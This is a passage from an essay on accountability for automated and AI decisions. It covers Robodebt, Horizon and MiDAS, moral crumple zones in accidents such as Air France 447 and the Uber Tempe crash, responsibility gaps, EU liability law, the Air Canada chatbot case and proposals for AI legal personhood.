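In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told patients in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The patients can therefore argue that the insurer broke a promise of human judgement, without having to show that the law requires it. The judge didn't decide whether the allegations were true.

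### Officials without machines

The older arrangements were not necessarily good. In the year to September 2016, judges changed the Michigan agency's decision in 41 percent of the appeals they heard, counting cases of all kinds. These were only the decisions people chose to appeal, often with new evidence, but the figure doesn't suggest that the agency's ordinary decisions were reliable.

People also discriminate without software. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented job applications to employers in Boston and Chicago for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Applicants with white-sounding names received 50 percent more calls than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. An employer who discriminated this way, one application at a time, might never notice the pattern.

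Automation can also reach people whom human officials would miss. Since 2015 Austria has paid family allowance after most births without an application. The registry office passes on the details of the birth, and the tax office pays if it has all the information it needs. In the United States, a 2004 law requires school districts to check their pupils against the list of households that receive food assistance, and to give the matching children free school meals without an application from their parents.

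This is data matching, the technique behind Robodebt and MiDAS, but a failed match does much less damage. A child the computer misses can still get free meals if a parent applies on paper. A parent who ignores the letter loses nothing, whereas people who didn't reply could be given a debt in Australia or found to have committed fraud in Michigan. However, an agency may make an automatic award by mistake and ask for the money back years later, so safeguards on recovering money matter even for a programme that only gives it out.

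### Silence and the burden of proof

The failures have more to do with who bore the burden of proof than with the absence of a person. Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon each turned a discrepancy between records into a debt or an accusation, and left the accused to disprove it. Often they could not get the evidence they needed. Australians had to find payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Subpostmasters needed technical records that Fujitsu held. The American matching law of 1988 had already put the burden of proof on federal agencies.

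A human reviewer would have helped only if they could find out something the computer didn't know. Before 2015, Australian compliance officers could ask an employer which weeks someone had worked. Michigan's investigators often lacked a weekly breakdown of wages and used an average instead. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County who noticed faulty scores could look at the family's records as well as the score.

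Each institution also had a financial reason not to check its decisions closely. Robodebt's savings were already in the budget, Michigan wanted revenue, the Post Office collected the shortfalls, and an insurer saves money when a patient goes home early. By contrast, automatic school meals cost the government money, so officials have a financial reason to check that the matches are correct.

Correcting mistakes one at a time helped to hide how common they were. The Australian department obeyed the tribunal's ruling in each case but changed nothing else. The Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. An insurer that reverses a denial on appeal can go on issuing similar denials to people who don't appeal. An outside body could have spotted such patterns early, without access to the software, by counting how often appeals succeeded and for what reason.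 In Australia, the tribunal's members were already recording those reasons.

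## Who is blamed when an automated decision goes wrong?

The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters over shortfalls that Horizon's errors had created, and Australia needed a royal commission to find out which officials were behind Robodebt. Long before these cases, researchers who study computing and society had described how blame can fall on whoever is closest to the machine, and how sometimes nobody accepts it.

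### Systems that nobody answers for

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who sat on the HEW committee, warned in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that organisations were coming to depend on programs that nobody understood or answered for. He had already explained how this happens in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). His examples were military, such as the systems that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers worked on these for years, adding one technique after another until the program ran. By the time it went into use, most of them had moved on, and no person or small group understood all of it. Officers acted on rules that nobody could state. The rules were also hard to change, because a large change to a program that nobody understands will probably break it.

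Weizenbaum concluded that with systems such as target-selection programs, "responsibility has altogether evaporated". He compared them with Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics. Programming errors aside, a user who thought Mathlab was wrong was disagreeing with a mathematical theory. A target-selection program rested on no theory, so an officer who disliked its answer had nothing to argue against. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could at least read what was written, imagine its author and disagree.

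Weizenbaum's claim that responsibility has "evaporated" is too strong, even by his own account. He held computer scientists responsible for what they built and wanted them to be frank about its limits. He also accused policy makers of abdicating responsibility, which they could do only if they had it. His evidence shows that people declined to answer for a system, but not that nobody should have. This can happen even when a program is easy to understand, as with Robodebt, whose arithmetic anyone could have checked.

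### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum looked for more ordinary reasons why nobody accepts blame. She relied on Joel Feinberg's account, under which people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action helped to cause it, and described four barriers that keep such people from having to answer for the harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer and colleagues including Nissenbaum, updates her account of these barriers for machine learning.

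One barrier to assigning blame is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of naming a responsible person when many people each contributed a part. Nissenbaum's example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. So many people had worked on it, from programmers to executives, that it was hard to see what any one of them had done wrong.

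Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a system. Suppose a bank adapts a model that a large technology company trained on data from elsewhere, and the model rejects too many applicants from one district. The fault could lie in the data, the original model or the bank's changes. Cooper and colleagues think such a fault can be traced, but that an outsider would find it hard to do so.

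Another barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard of programming. Which bugs count as unavoidable changes over time, because a new testing tool can make it negligent to miss a bug that would once have been bad luck. Machine learning has made the excuse that errors are unavoidable more plausible. If a model for detecting skin cancer is right 94 percent of the time, its developers can describe every missed tumour as part of the expected 6 percent, even though somebody decided that 94 percent was good enough to use on patients.

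People also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet causes the death but has no intentions. Some make a more sophisticated argument that mathematics is to blame. Journalists reported racial bias in COMPAS, the risk score used in the Loomis case. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that statistical definitions of fairness conflict. They often do, but Northpointe still had to choose which definition its product would meet.

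Nissenbaum's last barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. The credit agency SCHUFA took a similar position when it kept its credit-scoring weights secret but said the lenders made the decisions.

None of the barriers is built into computers. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers could have dismissed discriminatory results as an inherent property of machine learning, but many treated them as a fault to correct. The barriers explain how programmers and companies avoid blame, but not whether the blame then disappears or falls on someone else.

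### From the counter to the design office

In public administration, automation has changed the jobs of some of the people who ought to answer for decisions. Dutch officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. They might give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how this freedom disappeared. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then specified the assessment in such detail that the computer could decide by itself and print the letter. A person looked at the application only if the student formally objected.

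Dutch traffic fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could lower the fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. After that, cameras and computers issued fixed fines, and the law no longer allowed reductions for missing signs. The new agency that collected the fines at first left its telephone number off the notices, as Robodebt's staff did years later.

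Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moved discretion to the people who design the system rather than eliminating it. Someone has to decide what a vague term in a statute means before a program can apply it. The designers of the student grant system, for instance, built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected it. A designer who misreads a rule affects everyone it covers, not just the students on one official's list, and never meets any of them.

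When software makes the original decision, a student who appeals is getting a first human judgement rather than a second. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) add in *Automated Discretion* that judges also have less freedom, because lawmakers write very detailed rules so that software can apply them. A judge can check whether the computer followed the rule, but has little room to ask whether the rule suits the person in court.

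The person may also appeal to the wrong office. Dutch tax computers decided about 90 percent of 11 million returns a year, and the resulting income figures went into a national database that other agencies used for means-tested payments. A claimant with a wrong figure has to get it corrected at the source and then hope that the correction reaches the other agencies. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, staff sometimes could not delete a wrong entry and could only attach a note. In child benefit, even the IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. Weizenbaum made the same complaint about the Pentagon.

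Leaving decisions to clerks had its own faults. A clerk could look out of the window to see which applicants came by car, and automation removes that chance to judge them by appearances. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which expert systems improved the legal quality of decisions. They want to keep those gains and make designers answerable by having parliament review how software translates its laws, publishing the decision trees, and adding hardship clauses for cases the rules did not foresee. On paper, ministers and senior managers already approve each new software application, so they are formally responsible. But a minister who approves software without understanding it is rubber-stamping more decisions than any clerk could.

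### Moral crumple zones

Operators remained visible as designers became less so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash (Elish 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*).

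Much of the evidence comes from two accidents, one of which is Three Mile Island. That accident began when maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed that these valves were closed, and the instruments also failed to show that another valve was open. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

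Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission described systemic problems, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. The managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged equipment and had kept the reactor running, and they had told workers to cut corners on valve tests. These were human errors too, but the phrase usually refers to operators' mistakes.

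In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the protections that normally keep an Airbus from stalling. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. At the steepest angle, the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

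News reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus had known about icing in these sensors and had begun replacing them. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbuses, so they had little practice flying by hand, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

Elish's best argument is that the rules for approving autopilots can put the blame on the pilot even if nobody intends them to. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, and American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. If the autopilot gives that much time and the handover still goes wrong, the software has met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

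### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video showed her looking down until just before the impact. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

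The National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 final report that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. The software kept reclassifying her, and it could not recognise a pedestrian who crossed away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In the autumn before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

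In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the company's employee, for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber paid a settlement to members of Herzberg's family.

This case resembles a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez had more control than the Air France pilots did. The safety board named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Her conviction is therefore defensible on its own, and the better evidence for Elish is that nobody else was convicted. The board also criticised Uber's safety culture, its poor supervision of drivers and its failure to guard against their complacency. Uber had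 given one person a task that people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague who might have noticed her distraction.

### What would count against the idea?

Elish gives one counterexample herself. Some technicians operating the Therac-25 gave repeated radiation doses because the machine wrongly indicated that it had not delivered any. The technicians were the nearest humans, but the New York Times blamed a "computer mistake" in a headline. Elish explains that the facts emerged slowly, so investigators had identified the manufacturer's fault before the story became news, and that the technicians could not have known about the malfunction.

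The courts have since complicated one of her main cases. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over Flight 447. It held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*. A lower court had acquitted both in 2023, finding mistakes but no proof that those mistakes caused the crash. The presiding appeal judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain in which the pilots acted.

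That reasoning is close to Elish's, but the outcome is the opposite of a crumple zone, since the companies, not the pilots, took all the legal blame. The contrast deserves limited weight, because the pilots died in the crash and prosecutors could not have charged them. The verdict also came 17 years later, and the maximum fine of €225,000 each amounts to a few minutes of either company's revenue, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash*. Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court.

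The concept would explain very little if it counted every blamed operator as confirmation and every other case as a special exception. For a fairer test, researchers could ask engineers to rate how much control each operator had in a large set of accidents, using only the technical record, and then compare those ratings with the headlines, charges and verdicts. If blame generally matched control, the concept would be wrong. If operators were blamed beyond their degree of control at first, and less as investigations went on, it would be right about news coverage but less accurate about courts. Elish's cases fit this pattern fairly well, but she chose them to illustrate the concept, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

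### The responsibility gap

Elish assumes that other people deserve some of the blame that operators receive. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves blame. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no person meets the usual conditions for blame.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which means that they can know how it will behave and can influence its behaviour.
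2. Some machines learn while in use, so their makers and operators can't predict or control everything they will later do.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of what these machines do.
4. Society is unlikely to give such machines up, so it must expect harms for which it can't fairly blame anyone.

The responsibility gap created by machines that learn differs from the problem of many hands, in which guilty people exist but are hard to identify. For example, a lender's scoring model might retrain itself every night and one day begin to refuse nurses, for reasons that nobody programmed into it. Robodebt is a poor example of this gap because its formula did not learn from data.

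The usual reply is to dispute the first step. The lender could not predict that the model would come to disadvantage nurses, but it knew that the model would change in unpredictable ways and used it anyway. Someone who lets a dog of uncertain temper loose in a playground can't escape blame by saying that nobody knew which child it would bite. The philosopher Deborah Johnson has made a related argument that whether a gap opens depends on human choices about design and responsibility, and that the technology doesn't make one inevitable.

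This reply works well when an organisation deploys a system carelessly, but it is weaker when deploying the system was a good choice. Suppose a hospital tests a diagnostic program thoroughly, finds that it misses fewer tumours than the doctors do, and monitors it closely. The program then misses a tumour in a way that no one could have foreseen. The hospital chose to use the program and should answer the patient's questions, but it is hard to see what the hospital did wrong. Matthias seems right that blame would be unfair here. But such harms have always occurred in medicine, and patients can still be owed an explanation and perhaps money.

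The responsibility gap is real but smaller than Matthias suggested, and organisations have a motive to exaggerate it. A company that claims nobody could have predicted an error should have to show how hard it tried to predict it. One safeguard is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's "tracing" condition for weapons, which requires at least one person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. If that person's understanding is only nominal, the organisation has just chosen in advance who will take the blame.

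### Overseers with one option

Organisations often try to make someone responsible for automated decisions by appointing a human overseer. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how an overseer's sense of responsibility changes when software limits their choices. In the study, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with up to seven seconds to choose an action in each. The screen always listed six actions, but software greyed out none, two, four or five of them as unsafe, depending on the participant's group. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

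People with a single available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to it and known less about the situation. These correspond to the two conditions philosophers usually set for moral responsibility, causing the outcome and understanding what one is doing. The developer's rating stayed about the same in every group, so the overseers who felt less responsible had not shifted the blame to the developer. In their view, some of the responsibility they no longer felt belonged to nobody.

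The single-option group also made the best decisions, because the software was accurate and left them little room for error. Having two options instead of six did not significantly improve decisions. An organisation may therefore have to choose between an overseer who gets better results and one who feels responsible for them. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require a human at all if the organisation chooses the first kind of overseer.

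The study used simulated drone crashes and measured how responsible people felt, which is different from whether they were responsible. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, so a company could exploit this by adding a useless second button to make its overseers feel accountable. Those overseers would then feel guilty as well as take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices.

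### Who pays?

A court can make a company pay for a harm without finding anyone to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, which mainly concerns who must compensate the victim. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for some harms that many people contributed to. The victim then doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, and those best placed to prevent the harm must pay for it.

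The European Union has had strict liability for defective products since 1985. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. If the software in an insulin pump learns from a patient's readings and then gives her a dangerous dose, she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm.

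The directive removes much of the protection that Nissenbaum described. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and her claim is likely to be right. If several companies are liable, she can recover the full amount from any of them, leaving the companies to divide it among themselves. Licence terms can't exclude this liability. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold, so the manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by saying that the pump changed.

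Unless national law rules it out, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Makers of unpredictable systems will presumably try to use this defence, which could reopen part of Matthias's responsibility gap.

A bigger limitation is that the directive compensates people only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves give rise to a claim. European law will therefore make it easier to sue over a faulty pump than over most of the decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR was written for. An applicant wrongly refused a loan gets nothing under the directive, and neither does a warehouse worker who loses her job because of a broken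 scanner.

The GDPR gives such people a separate claim for compensation, which can include distress. They must prove that the organisation broke the regulation and that the breach harmed them. The organisation avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The claim is more useful against a bank that ignored Article 22 than against one that followed every procedure and still made a bad decision.

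The European Commission had planned to cover more of these cases with its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022. The directive would have applied to claims based on fault, including some over discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Under certain conditions, courts could have presumed that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to establish the fault, for example by showing that the company had broken a duty under the AI Act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

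The proposal would not have helped people harmed by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. Its preamble excluded these cases on the grounds that tracing harm to a person who made the decision is no harder than usual. A loan refusal can be traced to the clerk who signed it, but the signature may not show who was at fault. If the clerk had two minutes to decide and a manager who disliked disagreement, ordinary fault law still points the applicant towards the clerk, who had the least say.

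Without the proposal, a job applicant who suspects that hiring software discriminated against her must rely mostly on national law and existing equality rules. The equality rules require the employer to disprove discrimination once she establishes facts that suggest it. But the most useful facts concern how the software treated other applicants, and she has no general right to see them. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to know whether the employer had hired someone else, although a court may count the employer's refusal to disclose any information as part of the evidence.

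## Could the machine itself be held responsible?

A company can own property, sign contracts, go to court and pay damages because the law gives it legal personhood, even though it has no body or feelings. Legislators could give the same status to a bank's lending software, and an applicant whom the software wrongly refused could then sue the software itself.

As Liebman (2026) explains in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, lawyers usually call anything that holds legal rights or duties a person, whether or not it is human. Roman law gave rights to temples, and admiralty courts still hear cases against ships. A legal person can have some rights or duties without having others. A baby can own property but generally can't be liable for negligence. American law once punished enslaved people for crimes even though it treated them as property. So a legislature could give a machine the duty to pay damages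 and almost no other duties or rights.

None of this settles whether a machine matters morally. American companies have a constitutional right to free speech, but it doesn't follow that they have a moral right to it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that an AI system without any feelings could in principle be a person in the moral and political sense, if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. They don't think current systems have either. If a system had both, the reason to give it legal rights would be its own claims on other people. Most proposals for machine personhood have had a more practical purpose, such as compensating victims.

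### A program as trustee

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether a program could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined this happening in three stages. At first, the program makes investments and pays the beneficiaries, while a human trustee makes the final decisions and checks its work. Then people who set up trusts notice that trusts do worse when the human overrides the program, so they instruct the trustee to follow its advice. One trustee can now handle tens of thousands of trusts, signing whatever the program prepares. Finally, someone setting up a trust names the program as trustee to save the human's fee.

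In the middle stage of Solum's story, the trustee is a human in the loop who approves the machine's decisions without really reviewing them. Nobody behaves badly to bring this about, since each step follows from better returns.

One objection is that a program serving as a trustee couldn't compensate a beneficiary for its mistakes, because it has no savings. Solum replies that it could buy insurance, possibly for less than a human would pay. Theft is a harder problem, because insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing and nobody can jail a program. If the purpose of punishment is deterrence, a program that can't steal doesn't need deterring. But if the purpose is to give wrongdoers what they deserve, or to teach the public how serious a trustee's duties are, punishing a program seems pointless. Solum calls this a deep problem, but adds that the same problem arises with companies, and courts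 convict them anyway. He concedes in a footnote that a more intelligent program might commit crimes on its own initiative, such as insider trading. The reply about deterrence therefore works only for programs too simple to do this.

The other objection is that a trustee needs judgement. Suppose a trust directs its trustee to invest in Imperial Russian bonds, and a revolution makes them worthless. Solum imagined the program buying more because they were so cheap. Trustees must also be fair, for instance when one beneficiary needs income now and another is waiting for the capital. Trust law has no separate category of simple trusts for less capable trustees, so a program would have to be able to handle hard cases before it could take on any trust.

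In 1992 no program could cope with such surprises. A current language model would have little trouble recognising that the bonds were worthless, so the objection about judgement is now much weaker. The objection about punishment has changed little since Solum wrote.

### The electronic person

The European Parliament took up the idea in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017 that asked the European Commission to propose legislation. The options it listed for the Commission to study included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and "a specific legal status for robots in the long run" (quoted in Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*). Under that status, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament asked the Commission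 to consider the status but didn't oblige it to propose one.

It still alarmed many specialists. The European Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for its legal affairs committee, had already advised against legal personality for robots. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter opposing it. They thought Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction. They also argued that a legal status modelled on a human being's might let robots claim human rights such as dignity or pay, while one modelled on a company's would require people behind the robot to represent and direct it.

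The Commission never proposed the status. Its expert group on liability concluded in 2019 that it was unnecessary, because the law could hold existing persons responsible. Parliament reached the same conclusion in another resolution in October 2020. The EU updated its rules on defective products instead.

### A fund or a shield?

Supporters of a limited legal status for machines want victims to have a clear defendant and a fund that can pay them. Victims could then be compensated even when so many people were involved that it is hard to tell who was responsible (the problem of many hands), or when nobody was at fault (a responsibility gap).

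AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) adds that courts might be able to give AI agents a reason to obey the law, even if the agents felt nothing. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and a court could take these away.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, For, and By the People*, argue against legal personhood for machines. They believe that a legal system should serve the people it already recognises, and conclude that the difficulty of holding electronic persons accountable outweighs any moral interest that personhood might protect. One danger is that people would use the machine to avoid liability. Suppose a bank registers its lending software as an electronic person with €100,000. The software wrongly refuses 500 applicants, and each loses €1,000. If the law lets them sue only the software, each gets €200, and the bank keeps its profits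 from the loans the software approved.

Something similar happened with the International Tin Council, which a group of governments set up to support the price of tin. When it ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member states, but the British courts held that the council, as a separate legal person, was responsible for its own debts.

The other danger is that nobody could punish the machine in a way that matters. A fine hurts no one unless the owner has to replace the money, and a program can't feel shame or go to prison. AI Frontiers' argument about agents would answer this if agents reliably changed their behaviour to avoid penalties, but AI Frontiers concedes that much more work is needed to find out whether they would. An owner could also shut down an agent that had lost its assets and start an identical one with a clean record.

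Company law has long dealt with the first danger. Shareholders normally risk only what they invest, and they can invest very little. Legislators therefore require banks to hold minimum capital and vehicle owners to carry insurance, and courts occasionally make shareholders pay when they have abused the company form. Defenders of electronic persons can reply to Bryson and colleagues that the same rules would limit the same abuse by machine owners.

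This is a fair reply, although those rules have sometimes failed. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi hit a pedestrian. The company that owned the taxi had only two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The pedestrian claimed that the man behind it had divided his fleet among ten such companies. New York's highest court refused to hold him personally liable merely because the company couldn't pay enough, and said that raising the minimum was a matter for the legislature.

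So the safeguard depends on the minimum cover that legislators set. To protect the 500 applicants fully, they would have to require €500,000. The bank would then pay for the harm through its premiums, much as it would if the law made the bank liable and required it to insure. With that much cover, the software's legal status would add little beyond a defendant for victims to name. It might still help a victim who couldn't tell which firm to sue, although the EU's new product liability rules already help such victims with some kinds of harm.

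### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline seemed to use its software to avoid liability, even though the software had no new legal status. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. The airline's real policy, on another page of the website, didn't allow this, and the airline refused him the discount. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$800.

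In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

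The tribunal itself drew out the theory that the chatbot was a separate entity, so the case is weaker evidence of corporate strategy than it first appears. An employee represented the airline and apparently offered no evidence about what the chatbot was or who had designed it, according to the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024). A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but the tribunal's reasoning was ordinary, and most courts would probably reach the same result.

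California wrote a similar principle into law in 2025, and it applies whether or not an AI system could ever be a person. Under Assembly Bill 316, a developer can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025).

### States that deny personhood

Other states have tried to settle that question in advance. Idaho was the first, in 2022, though AI was almost an afterthought. Liebman's account of the hearings shows that Tammy Nichols, the state representative who sponsored the bill, worried mainly about rights for rivers, trees and farm animals. She also told colleagues that a planned brothel in Texas had been preparing to give its robots workers' rights. Her first draft denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects", terms that might have included human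 beings and companies. Her revised version said "nonhuman animals" and preserved the status of companies.

Utah's 2024 law bars courts and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged the law under the state constitution, but in May 2025 a trial court dismissed the case without deciding whether the law was valid.

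By September 2026 legislators had introduced such bills in twelve states. AI Frontiers counts four that had enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Liebman would leave out North Dakota, because its legislature removed the prohibition from the bill and passed only a general definition of "person" for reading state statutes. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Oklahoma wasn't among the four.

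The newer bills are more directly about AI, and several sponsors want to keep people responsible for it. In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett wants to stop defendants from saying "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to the newsletter article *What is a person*. He also cites the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor, Maynard, gave the example of a company that blames a crash on its self-driving car (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*).

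The worry about blame is reasonable, but a ban on personhood does little about it. American courts didn't treat AI systems as persons before these laws, so companies had no such person to blame. The bans also don't establish who is liable. California's rule is more useful to a victim because it directly removes the excuse that the AI was to blame. The bans may be easy to get around because, as AI Frontiers points out, they don't address whether software can run a company, which would be a legal person even if its manager wasn't.

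The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws or bills expires or requires legislators to revisit the question, and suggests that Oklahoma could have added a ten-year limit. A time limit seems sensible for legal status, which legislators can grant or withhold. The bills in Ohio and Missouri also declare that AI systems aren't conscious or sentient, but a vote can't change whether that is true.

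### Someone to hold the duty

As long as a machine can't hold legal duties, a person or a company has to hold the duties that come with its decisions. This is one reason to name a human for each decision, separate from the dignity of the person affected. But it is a limited reason, because a company can hold most of these duties. For example, a refused applicant who is owed €1,000 is better off with a claim against the bank than against its clerk.

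Some things require an individual because a company can't do them by itself, such as going to prison or sitting down with an applicant to explain a refusal. Solum notes that even a company that serves as a trustee acts through its directors.

But naming someone doesn't give them control, and the trustee in Solum's second stage could easily become a moral crumple zone. If the program lost a beneficiary's money, it would make more sense to question whoever chose the program and gave one person so many trusts to sign for.
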